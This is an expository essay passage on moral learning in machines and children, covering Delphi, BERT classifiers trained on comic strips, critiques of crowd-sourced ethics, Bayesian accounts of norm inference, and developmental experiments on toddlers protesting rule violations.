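Even if wrong acts share a pattern, a machine may not be able to tell from data alone which norms it should adopt. Luca Rivelli argues for this in a paper in the proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025), using an "ethical no-free-lunch principle" that combines a point from David Hume, a result from machine learning and a problem in applied ethics.

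Hume observed that no description of what people do entails what they ought to do. A self-driving car that learns from aggressive city drivers will put speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Rivelli thinks training on works of ethics would not solve the problem, because a network would treat "lying is wrong" as a fact about which words tend to follow which. If the training texts include rival theories, nothing in them determines which one the machine should follow, and developers who include only one theory have made that choice themselves.

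The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning show that every learning method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The letters illustrate why, since any guess about the two open cases is right half the time on average across the four ways of labelling them. A method does better only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem. Rivelli argues that choosing those assumptions can be an ethical decision. Suppose a hospital uses a simple statistical model to decide which patients are at high risk. If the model raises the alarm only when the estimated probability reaches 80%, the hospital saves money on false alarms but misses more early cases.

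The last obstacle is applying the norm. An abstract principle rarely settles what to do for a particular patient, and the people the decision affects have claims of their own. Rivelli considers this the weakest of the three obstacles because machines that learn continuously from their surroundings might partly overcome it.

The no-free-lunch theorems are a poor reason to treat morals as special, since the theorems apply to image recognition too. Machine learning works because the problems people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. Hume's point is more specific to norms, but it applies to every way of learning them. Parents choose what their children hear about, and a norm taught in one sentence reflects somebody's choice as much as a norm taught with a million labels. Rivelli's argument gives good grounds for holding developers responsible for what their machines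 learn, but not for preferring one-shot learning to statistical learning.

### Early tests

Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained small networks on brief cases in which one person kills another or lets the other die, with a motive and a consequence. Each case came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, but Guarini gave the networks no moral principles. He concluded that a learner might classify a fair range of cases without consulting moral principles.

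Guarini thought that reclassifying cases was different from classifying them. People sometimes notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, look for the difference between them, and decide whether it matters. If it does not, they change one of the verdicts. He argued that moral principles best explain how they do this. The networks' success at classification was also limited because Guarini had already broken each case down into an act, a motive and a consequence, so the networks did not have to find the relevant features in an untidy account of what happened.

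*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) instead used ordinary sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character in each sentence determines its label. The researchers collected 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and used half the sentences for training and half for testing.

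The best network was BERT, a pretrained language model. It classified 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before it saw any of the comics, and 90.8% after fine-tuning on about 700 sentences. A network without that kind of pretraining reached 75.4% at best. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the strip's labels 81.8% of the time.

BERT had been trained on hundreds of examples from the strip and the people had not, so its better performance does not show that it had learned more about good behaviour than they had. The instructions may also have put the people at a disadvantage. The researchers told raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, but good behaviour can be surprising too, as when a child shares his last biscuit.

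Frazier and colleagues then tested the networks on other kinds of story, taken from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and from summaries of science fiction films and television shows. Five people labelled each event. The researchers kept 555 events from *Plotto*, on which at least four of the five agreed, and 445 from science fiction, on which all five agreed.

| Network | Training on the new stories? | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
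|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the comics | No | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, trained on the comics | No | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, trained on the comics | Yes | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, trained on the comics | Yes | 83.8% | 83.9% |

The published error rates imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done as well as BERT did without further training. For science fiction, about 63% of the events had the same label. On a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, BERT scored 0.34 on *Plotto* and 0.38 on science fiction, so a little of what it learned from the comics did carry over.

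### Delphi

The largest experiment of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities first released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. Delphi takes a short description of an act and outputs a judgement such as "it's rude". The judgement changes with the context. For example, Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

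Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The researchers assembled it from four existing datasets, labelled mostly by American crowdworkers. They generated some of the judgements automatically from others, so not all 1.7 million are separate human opinions. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the statement that it is rude to do so, and taught Delphi to reject the new statement. They also added questions, changes of wording and extra context.

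Delphi's network had 11 billion parameters and had already been pretrained, then trained further on common-sense questions. It learned from the Norm Bank statistically, by gradient descent on a very large scale. This training took 400,000 updates with 16 examples each, or 6.4 million examples in all, so each judgement appeared about four times.

The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 examples that it had not seen. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and a majority accepted the answer in 92.8% of cases.

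Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, fewer than 2,000. The full set raised accuracy to 93.2%, so a thousand times as much data cut the errors roughly in half. More varied examples also helped. Jiang and colleagues compared training on bare acts, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture gave 89.7% accuracy and the bare acts 87.1%, even though the mixture was one-seventh the size.

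These results weaken the claim that gradient descent always needs huge numbers of moral examples. As with GPT-3, though, pretraining had come first.

The researchers also wrote 259 new situations in which added details could change the verdict. When a detail made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the same amount.

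### Delphi's errors

Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. It could misjudge "performing genocide if it creates jobs", apparently because the pleasant ending outweighed the atrocity. It correctly called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rejection rate was highest, at 6.07%, for descriptions of social and economic position, such as "homeless people". When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated many of the original statements as claims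 about how the world is rather than how it ought to be, which is the distinction Hume drew.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they collected 78,131 questions that visitors had put to Delphi's website, many of them about race, gender or religion, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. Further training on these corrections lowered the share of rights that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. Delphi was still learning from labelled cases, but the researchers had chosen these cases to fill a known gap.

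The second remedy adds explicit rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the program rephrases the sentence and splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges each version and each part. The program then adds verdicts from ten general moral principles, such as "do not kill", marks the verdicts that contradict each other, and looks for the overall answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. This version was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of deliberately difficult questions that describe atrocities in pleasant terms, and 2.0% less accurate on the everyday cases in the Norm Bank.

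### Objections to learning ethics from a crowd

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticised the first version of Delphi and the whole project of predicting moral judgements from text. Their most basic objection concerns what such training can achieve. A network like Delphi learns to make the following quantity as small as possible:

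−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is a description of a situation, jₙ is the judgement an annotator gave, and p is the probability that the network assigns to that judgement. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators call an act acceptable and 40 call it wrong. The quantity is smallest when the network gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.6. If the network then prints only its most likely answer, it prints "acceptable", just as it would if all 100 had called the act acceptable. At best, the network reproduces the judgements that a particular group of annotators held when they were asked.

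Majority opinion does not settle moral questions, although it is excellent evidence on some other questions. Talat and colleagues mention a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close, but somebody could check that weight. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe, and in some areas most people share it, yet that does not make discrimination against them right. Slavery also once had broad support. Communities change such views through argument and dissent, and a system that only reports the majority's view gives nobody a chance to argue back.

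Talat and colleagues also think that the labels mix up different kinds of judgement. Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" if you are allergic to soy, and gives the answer "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant. The Mormon case concerns religion, while the other two concern health. Short descriptions leave out context that might matter. In one experiment, people made different choices in a moral dilemma when they acted it out in virtual reality than when they read about it.

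Talat and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but Delphi recombines these into verdicts that none of them gave. The researchers would prefer machines that, like seat belts, are safe without making moral judgements of their own.

Jiang and colleagues accept some of this in the journal version. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of a particular group, mainly educated white Americans, without endorsing them, and say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They argue that learning from examples gives researchers less power than the alternative, in which somebody has to choose the principles. They also follow John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able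 to correct those judgements. The version of Delphi with explicit rules is a first attempt at this.

Delphi's researchers are less willing to separate moral judgements from the rest. They include both moral and conventional norms, citing some moral psychologists' doubts that the distinction is coherent. Delphi labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude", and its 92.8% accuracy covers safety, manners and morals together. We therefore cannot tell from that score whether Delphi would still label an act wrong if the local authorities allowed it, which is what Turiel asked children.

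The objection about majorities is a strong argument against using Delphi as a judge, but a weaker argument that networks cannot learn norms, because a community's norms do depend on what its members do and demand. A child who grows up among prejudiced people is also likely to learn their prejudices, but she can later question them. Delphi's training gave it no comparable way to revise its views.

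### Small edits to moral stories

A model can also reach high accuracy by relying on superficial clues. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested for this using *Moral Stories*, one of the datasets in the Norm Bank. Each entry contains a norm, a situation, a person's intention, a moral and an immoral action, and the consequences of each action. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had labelled 99.55% of 2,000 test cases correctly.

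Fitzgerald then rewrote cases by hand to form contrast sets, groups of test cases that differ slightly from the originals. In 188 of the rewritten cases, a small edit, sometimes of only three to five words, reversed the correct label. For example, Fitzgerald changed a story about a child giving classmates cigarettes so that the child gives them candy cigarettes. Accuracy on the 188 cases fell to 51.58%, so in almost half of them the classifier gave the label that was correct before the edit. When the edit changed only an object, as with the cigarettes, accuracy was 26%, though there were only 23 such cases.

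Loaded wording misled the classifier too. Fitzgerald added phrases that stated the wrong verdict, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and accuracy fell to 77%. More indirect hints lowered it to 59%. Replacing the norm in the entry with a misleading one barely changed accuracy, which stayed at 98%. That stability is useful if the new norm is bad, but a system that learns norms from instruction would have to respond to the norms it is given, and this classifier hardly did.

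One person made the edits and chose the new labels, some of which are debatable. The classifier was also much smaller than Delphi, which did well when its own developers added details to simple acts. Even so, the fall from 99.55% to about half is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain. The classifier had learned clues that worked for the original stories but often failed for the edited versions.

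### Where accuracy stands now

Delphi's advantage over general-purpose language models comes from comparisons with older models. In the journal version's comparison on the Norm Bank, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without worked examples. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is little evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. With up to 30 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 82.8%, higher than GPT-4 without examples. Thirty examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 much about right and wrong, so they probably helped mainly by showing what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

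Agreement with crowdworkers is also becoming less informative, because models now give detailed advice on cases that have no agreed label. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with answers from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, who may prefer a well-phrased answer to a correct one.

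Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to do it. In the 2026 *CORDA* tests, models misjudged some dilemmas even after reading an explicit order of priorities. These models are far more capable than the classifier that missed the candy cigarettes, but the wording of a case can still sway their verdicts when it should not.

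## Inferring moral rules from a few examples

Delphi's training data held 1.7 million judgements, far more than any child hears. Yet children grow up to draw moral distinctions that hardly any parents explain. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists conclude that some moral knowledge is innate. Others reply that a learner who weighs evidence well could infer the same distinctions from a handful of examples, in which case statistical learning would not always need so much data.

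### Distinctions that nobody teaches

One of these distinctions is between doing and allowing. Opening a flatmate's letter seems worse than failing to stop a guest from opening it. Another is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. It may help explain why people are more willing to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one, than to save the five by pushing a large man into its path. The death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, whereas pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley.

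Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, asked 125 adults in three experiments whether various acts were permissible. Men and women largely agreed in their verdicts but gave widely different reasons, and they consistently failed to state the principles behind their verdicts. They were often puzzled that small changes in a story's wording shifted their intuitions. The researchers compared these moral judgments with judgments about language, since people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Parents cannot explicitly teach principles they cannot state, so the researchers proposed that the principles come from an innate faculty.

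In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) gives two arguments for the theory. In the argument for moral grammar, he infers from the properties of people's moral judgements that the mind must contain a complex set of rules and concepts that produces them. The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is that what children see and hear is too meagre to explain how they come to have those rules. Two of Mikhail's candidate rules come from the law. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids, roughly, deliberately harmful contact with somebody who has not agreed to it. The principle of double effect sometimes permits a harm that is only a foreseen side effect of doing good. Mikhail says that the evidence as a whole gives the theory "at least modest support" and that none of it is conclusive.

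Susan Dwyer, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser also defend the comparison with language in *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010). They expect a small set of implicit rules to explain people's apparently unlimited capacity to judge new cases, and they accept that the theory must also explain how children acquire this capacity.

The argument does not show that an untaught principle is innate. People who cannot state a principle probably did not learn it from a statement, but they may have picked it up from examples without noticing. To rule this out, a nativist has to show that the examples are too few or too ambiguous for people to learn the principle from them.

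The distinctions may also be weaker than the trolley cases suggest. Feltz and May (2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants and found only a small difference between judgements of harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Some earlier studies had found no difference, especially when the harmful act involved no personal contact. A small average difference still needs explaining, but it is weaker evidence of a universal rule than a large one would be. Prinz (2007) argues in *Is Morality Innate* that morality is not innate, or at least that the evidence so far is unpersuasive.

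### What children hear

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) report in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that recorded conversations support Malle and colleagues' impression that parents rarely state rules. When parents do give young children moral instruction, they typically just say "no!" or "don't!", which leaves the child even more to infer than a full sentence would. A child who hears "don't!" as she reaches for her brother's letter has to work out whether the rule also applies to visitors and whether she must stop other people from reading the letter too.

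Nativists take such findings as proof that the evidence is poor, but the philosopher Shaun Nichols draws the opposite conclusion in *Rational Rules* (2021). *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains that parents in the recordings seem to tell children almost exclusively what the children themselves should or should not do. If the rules also required children to prevent other people's wrongdoing, parents would presumably complain now and then that a child had allowed something. The lack of such complaints is evidence that the rules cover only the child's own actions, although nobody intended it as a lesson.

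### The size principle

May illustrates the reasoning with dice. A friend has several dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times without telling you which it is. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but it would be a suspicious coincidence if the ten-sided one had. Any particular number has a 1 in 6 chance on the six-sided die and a 1 in 10 chance on the ten-sided die, so after 12 rolls the evidence favours the six-sided die by (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1.

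Bayesian statisticians call this the size principle. For a rule that covers a certain number of possible violations, and n observed examples that all fit it,

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size of rule)ⁿ

The left side is the probability of seeing exactly these examples if that rule is the true one. The learner's new confidence in each rule is this probability multiplied by her confidence before she saw any examples (the prior), rescaled so that the results for all the rules add up to 1.

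Suppose a child is choosing between two rules about letters. The narrow rule forbids opening someone's letter, reading one that lies open, and photographing one. The broad rule says that nobody's letters should be read without permission. It forbids the same three acts and three ways of allowing the harm: letting a brother open a letter, leaving one where guests will read it, and keeping quiet about a neighbour who reads other people's mail. The child then sees her mother scold someone for opening a letter. This example has a probability of 1/3 under the narrow rule and 1/6 under the broad one, so it favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1. If she sees four violations, all of the first three kinds, the probabilities are 1/81 and 1/1,296, and the evidence favours the narrow rule by 16 to 1. If she thought both rules equally likely at the start, her confidence in the narrow one rises from 50% to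 67% after one example and to 94% after four.

She has learned to distinguish doing from allowing, at least for letters, without anyone mentioning the distinction. She can also correct herself quickly. If her mother scolds someone for leaving a letter where the guests could read it, that example has a probability of zero under the narrow rule, so she switches to the broad one. This matters because, as May points out, people often wrong each other by omission, such as by not paying a debt or forgetting a birthday, and children have to learn those norms too.

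Nichols gives a similar account of harm used as a means. Intentional harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears complaints only about intentional harm should infer the narrower rule against intentional harm. The same reasoning applies to rules that bind only some people.

The calculation assumes that the child sees a fair sample of everything the rule forbids. Parents may comment on acts simply because acts are easier to notice than omissions. Suppose nine out of ten scoldings would concern the first three kinds of act even if the broad rule were the true one. Each example would then have a probability of 0.3 under the broad rule instead of 1/6, and four examples would favour the narrow rule by only about 1.5 to 1. The recordings of parents therefore support Nichols only if parents are silent about omissions because the rules don't forbid them, and not merely because omissions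 are harder to notice.

### Learning the rules of an invented island

Partington and colleagues tested whether people's inferences depend on the size of the group the examples come from. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 cartoon creatures called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The participants then watched a video that highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one of the two groups, each with the statement "This is against the rule." The participants judged whether the rule also applied to other creatures with ribbons.

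If only a fifth of the islanders are Glerks and all four offenders are Glerks, the rule probably concerns Glerks alone. If Glerks make up four-fifths of the island, the same four offenders are much weaker evidence for that rule. The researchers compared the adults' answers with those of an ideal learner that initially assigns both rules equal probability.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Ideal learner's confidence that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied the rule outside the offenders' group |
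|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

The adults' answers changed with the size of the group, in the predicted direction. Some psychologists think people automatically assume that a norm belongs to one group, but that bias would not explain the change, because equal shares of both groups wore ribbons throughout.

The amounts fit the formula less well. Partington and colleagues conclude that people lean towards rules that apply to everyone, but no single prior of this kind would produce the adults' answers. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, the adults must have initially favoured the rule for everyone by about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition, but by only a little over 2 to 1 in the 80% condition. Some participants may have been guessing, which would pull all the percentages towards the middle. The experiment shows that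 people notice the coincidence, but it doesn't show that they weigh it according to the formula.

The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of the usable trials when that group was small and in 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions. Even if people use the size principle to learn norms, young children do not seem to do so consistently.

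### Expectations about rules in general

One example favours the narrow rule about letters by only 2 to 1, which hardly counts as learning it. People seem to draw firmer conclusions from one example. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), participants who saw a single violation in which someone intentionally caused an outcome inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but did not forbid allowing it.

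An innate bias towards such rules would explain this. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people may have learned the bias instead. Most rules people meet forbid doing something, so people come to expect the next rule to do the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such an expectation about a whole class of hypotheses an overhypothesis. If nine of the ten rules a child already knows concern only what she does, she might start out favouring the narrow rule about letters by 9 to 1. A single violation then raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95%, so the rules she already knows allow her to learn this one from one example.

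Ayars and Nichols tested the idea in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing it. Those who learned the broader rules were more likely to think that the next rule was broad too. In the second study, three broad rules had a stronger effect than one. In the third, participants who had read about laws that people can break by accident were more likely to interpret a new rule the same way.

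These results show that a few minutes of experience can shift people's expectations, but not where those expectations originally came from. We would also see all three results if the bias were innate but adjustable.

Learners can also draw conclusions about acts that no rule mentions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023), 80 adults read about mice on a farm with four barns and only two rules. Half of them read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit those barns. Both groups then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The first group gave an average of 1.93 and the second 5.74. The explanation is that a helpful teacher who knows all the rules would not list two permitted barns if mice could go anywhere, so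 the list suggests that the other barns are off limits. Likewise, a list of two forbidden barns suggests that the others are open.

The inference is less certain for duties. When 40 other adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, they rated a visit to the green barn at 4.02, not reliably above the middle of the scale. Given such rules, children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion to adults. The paper's four authors include Mikhail, a prominent defender of innate moral grammar, and Nichols, who criticizes that theory from a statistical-learning perspective. Both agree that learners need some principle for judging acts the rules don't mention, and the experiment gives evidence that people can choose that principle to suit what they hear.

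Nichols also offers a statistical account of why people treat some norms as universal and others as local. May gives the example of a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month. The child might assume this is true everywhere until she hears people in films say July is in summer. The simplest explanation is then that both are right about where they live. On this account, children conclude that stealing is wrong everywhere because they hear near-universal agreement about it, but they hear disagreement about marrying cousins and infer that whether it is wrong depends on the community. This would help a learner separate moral norms from conventions. But it cannot be the only cue, because people have disagreed about abortion for decades and many on each side still think their own view holds for everybody.

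### How much other people matter

Prohibitions are only part of morals. A child also has to learn how much weight to give to her family, her friends and strangers when their interests conflict. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of how she might learn this from watching other people. In the model, a person i values an outcome by adding up her own welfare and everyone else's:

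U = (1 − γ) Rᵢ + γ Σ αᵢⱼ Rⱼ

Rᵢ is her own welfare, Rⱼ is the welfare of another person j, and γ determines how much she cares about others compared with herself. αᵢⱼ is the importance she gives to person j, and it comes mainly from weights on abstract relationships. The six principles are self, kin, shared group, all people, direct reciprocity (mutual help between two people) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider circle of cooperators).

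Suppose Anna puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on all people. She can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30. Her brother counts both as kin and as a person, so his α is 0.5, and helping him is worth −0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5 to her. A stranger's α is 0.2, and helping him is worth −2. Anna will probably help her brother but not the stranger.

An observer can reason backwards from these choices to Anna's weights and then predict how she will treat a sister who has not yet appeared. This is easier than learning separately what everyone thinks of everyone else. Among 20 people there are 380 values of α but only 120 weights, six for each person. The model is hierarchical because it also assumes that people's weights vary around their group's average. Learning about one member therefore helps the observer estimate the weights of the others, including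 people she has never met.

In the simulations, a learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices in a society of 20 people divided into two groups. The learner's relatives and other members of its own group made most of the choices. The learner soon estimated these people's weights well but remained uncertain about the other group. Abstract principles helped it generalise to new people and decisions, but even 500 observations are far from one-shot learning. It might learn much faster from instruction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the learner could infer from a sentence such as "Family comes first!" that kin should have the largest weight. Six principles can be ranked in 720 ways, and this would rule out 600 of them.

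A learner can know other people's values without sharing them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways in which people set their own weights. In external alignment, a learner moves her weights closer to those of the people she cares about, beginning with her caregivers. In internal alignment, she changes her weights when they conflict with her feelings about a particular person. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who has grown up with racist values and then becomes attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck can make his principles fit his feelings by giving less weight to race, and that change may extend to other black people.

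In one set of simulations, a quarter of the people in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, and impartial principles outweighed loyalty to family and group after three generations. When people mainly formed attachments within their own group, the same change took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, there was hardly any change. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence that societies change in this way.

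May describes a real change that looks similar. Americans of many ages and religious denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, probably in large part because friends and relatives they already loved came out. May doubts that Nichols's theory can explain this, since these people noticed a conflict between two of their own attitudes and weren't simply given a better sample of rule violations. Any complete account of moral learning must allow for this kind of revision, in which a learner rejects some of what her community taught her.

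### Moral learning as ordinary learning

In *Moral Learning* (2017), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that people learn about morals with the same mental processes they use to learn about causes, places and other minds. These processes constantly produce expectations and correct them when these turn out to be wrong. They continue into adulthood, so adults can still form new moral concepts and come to disagree with the norms around them.

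Railton cites research on rats in mazes to show how much a general learning process can achieve. A rat's brain builds a map of the maze, and while the rat rests, activity in the map traces routes the rat has taken and sometimes short cuts it has never tried. Railton thinks people similarly form models of how acts affect others, partly by imagining what it is like to be in those others' position.

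Railton's reply to nativists starts with language, because the argument from the poverty of the stimulus originated there. Even if infants have an innate language faculty, before they can use it they must pick out speech from other sounds, divide it into units that vary from speaker to speaker, and guess what adults are referring to. They learn to do all this with little or no explicit instruction. Railton suggests that if general learning can do this much with so little evidence, it might also do what nativists attribute to the innate faculty. Innate moral rules would raise a similar problem, since a child would still have to learn which events around her count as theft or betrayal.

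This makes an innate moral grammar less necessary but does not rule one out, because general learning processes could exist alongside a few inherited moral principles.

### Where the candidate rules come from

Nativists can object that the hard part is coming up with candidate rules, and that in every one of these models evolution or a programmer has to supply them. The ideal learner on the island considers only two rules, both chosen by the researchers. The child in the example about letters already understands intentions, causes, permission and the concept of a rule. In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the learner starts with the six principles and only estimates their weights.

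The size principle makes this problem worse. Suppose all four violations the child saw were acts of opening a letter. A rule against only opening letters covers one kind of act, so the formula favours it over the narrow rule by 3 to 1 after one example and by 81 to 1 after four. A still smaller rule would forbid only opening those four letters on those four days. Partington and colleagues note that a learner who started with equal confidence in every logically possible rule would end up with one that covered only the examples, and would learn nothing about new cases. The size principle is therefore useful only if the prior already favours sensible rules.

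One reply is that every learner, including one that recognises cats, needs some initial structure. Railton accepts this and questions only how much of that structure has to be about morals. A child needs the concepts of intention and cause to understand a game of hide-and-seek. Even if those concepts are innate, the distinction between intended and foreseen harm need not be, because she could build it from them.

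A second reply is that learners can acquire part of the structure from experience, as Ayars and Nichols propose for the bias towards rules about doing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise leave open whether sensitivity to their six principles is innate or learned from a larger space of possible concepts. This reply doesn't explain where that larger space comes from, and the learner still needs it. But it weakens the nativist's argument, because a learner that starts with very general concepts may not need innate principles that are specific to morality.

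The nativist's best remaining argument is that mature moral judgement may be too complex to learn from examples. The experiments used rules about ribbons and barns, but mature moral judgement also covers self-defence, duties to rescue and unreasonable risks, and nobody has shown that children could infer all of these from the examples they meet. Most of the participants were adults, who had already learned many norms and a language in which to think about them. The work of Nichols and colleagues therefore makes it plausible that people learn some moral distinctions statistically, but it does not establish that children learn most of them that way.

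The existence of this structure matters more to the argument against gradient descent than whether it is innate. A learner that starts with a short list of sensible rules can use statistics to choose between them after one or a few examples, so fast learning is not evidence against statistical learning. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that if developers build too little abstract structure into a machine, it will learn slowly and generalise badly, and if they build in too much, it may be unable to represent the variety of moral views that people hold.

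A network might acquire a suitable prior through gradient descent, although neither the size principle nor the hierarchical model requires it. Pretraining exposes a language model to an enormous number of rules, excuses and complaints, from which it could learn what norms are usually like. May suggests that deep learning systems might be able to learn human moral systems, and adds that if they failed under the conditions in which children learn, this might count against Nichols's theory. A fair test would give a machine a few examples of a new rule and roughly the language and experience of a four-year-old, rather than the vast training data of today's language models.

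## What children learn from one act or one instruction

In the island and farm experiments, the researchers always told participants there was a rule, and most participants were adults. Developmental psychologists have tested much younger children and given them much less help. In some of their experiments, a three-year-old sees one act, hears nothing about rules, and has to work out whether there is a norm. These experiments are the best evidence that people can learn a norm from a single example.

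### Protest as a sign of a norm

Two-year-olds cannot answer interview questions like Turiel's, and imitation alone does not show that they have learned a norm. A toddler who copies the way her father stacks blocks may only have noticed how he usually does it. If she objects when somebody else stacks them differently, she may well think that there is a right way. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) looked for such objections in *The Sources of Normativity*. An experimenter taught children a simple game, a hand puppet called Max joined in, and the researchers recorded whether the children objected when Max got it wrong.

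The first study tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In a game called "daxing", the experimenter pushed a building block across a foam board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. She also tilted the board so that the block slid in by itself, and treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, Max said he was going to dax, then tilted the board. In the control condition, the experimenter presented both methods as equally good, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

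Three-year-olds objected more often when tilting was a mistake, often using normative language such as "It does not go like this!" Two-year-olds did not reliably do so. They objected more often in the game than in the control condition only if plain commands such as "Take the stick!" counted as objections.

In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds all learned the same games, and Max always did the same thing, such as building with the blocks, but his announcement varied. The children objected if he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. A child who disliked seeing the blocks used that way would have objected in both cases. These children had learned that the rule applied only to people playing the game. This restriction is the context term in Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm. A group of 24 two-year-olds showed a similar pattern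 with simpler games.

The children learned quickly, but they had more information than a single example provides. The experimenter named the game, and in the second study she also explained the rules and played several turns with the child before Max arrived.

### One deliberate act

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed nearly all of this help in a test of 48 three-year-olds in Germany. Each child saw an adult rummage in her bag, pull out two odd objects, laugh in surprise, and do something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with the other. She behaved as if she had just thought of the action.

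A third of the children saw the adult do this deliberately after making eye contact with them and saying "Look!" Another third saw a stranger at a nearby table do it deliberately without paying them any attention. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" A puppet, which had been "asleep" throughout, then got much the same result with a different movement. Each child saw four such acts, with different objects each time.

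In a second experiment, with another 48 three-year-olds, the objects were rubbish. The adult had found them on the child's chair and put them in a bin bag, so the children had no reason to think the objects had a proper use.

| What the child saw | Trials with a protest, out of 4 (objects from a bag) | Trials with a protest, out of 4 (rubbish) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate act, with teaching signals | 1.56 | 0.94 |
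| Deliberate act, no teaching signals | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental act | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested about four times as often after a deliberate act as after an accident. If they had just got into the habit of correcting the puppet, they would have protested equally often in all three groups. A single deliberate act therefore changed how some of them judged the next person's behaviour.

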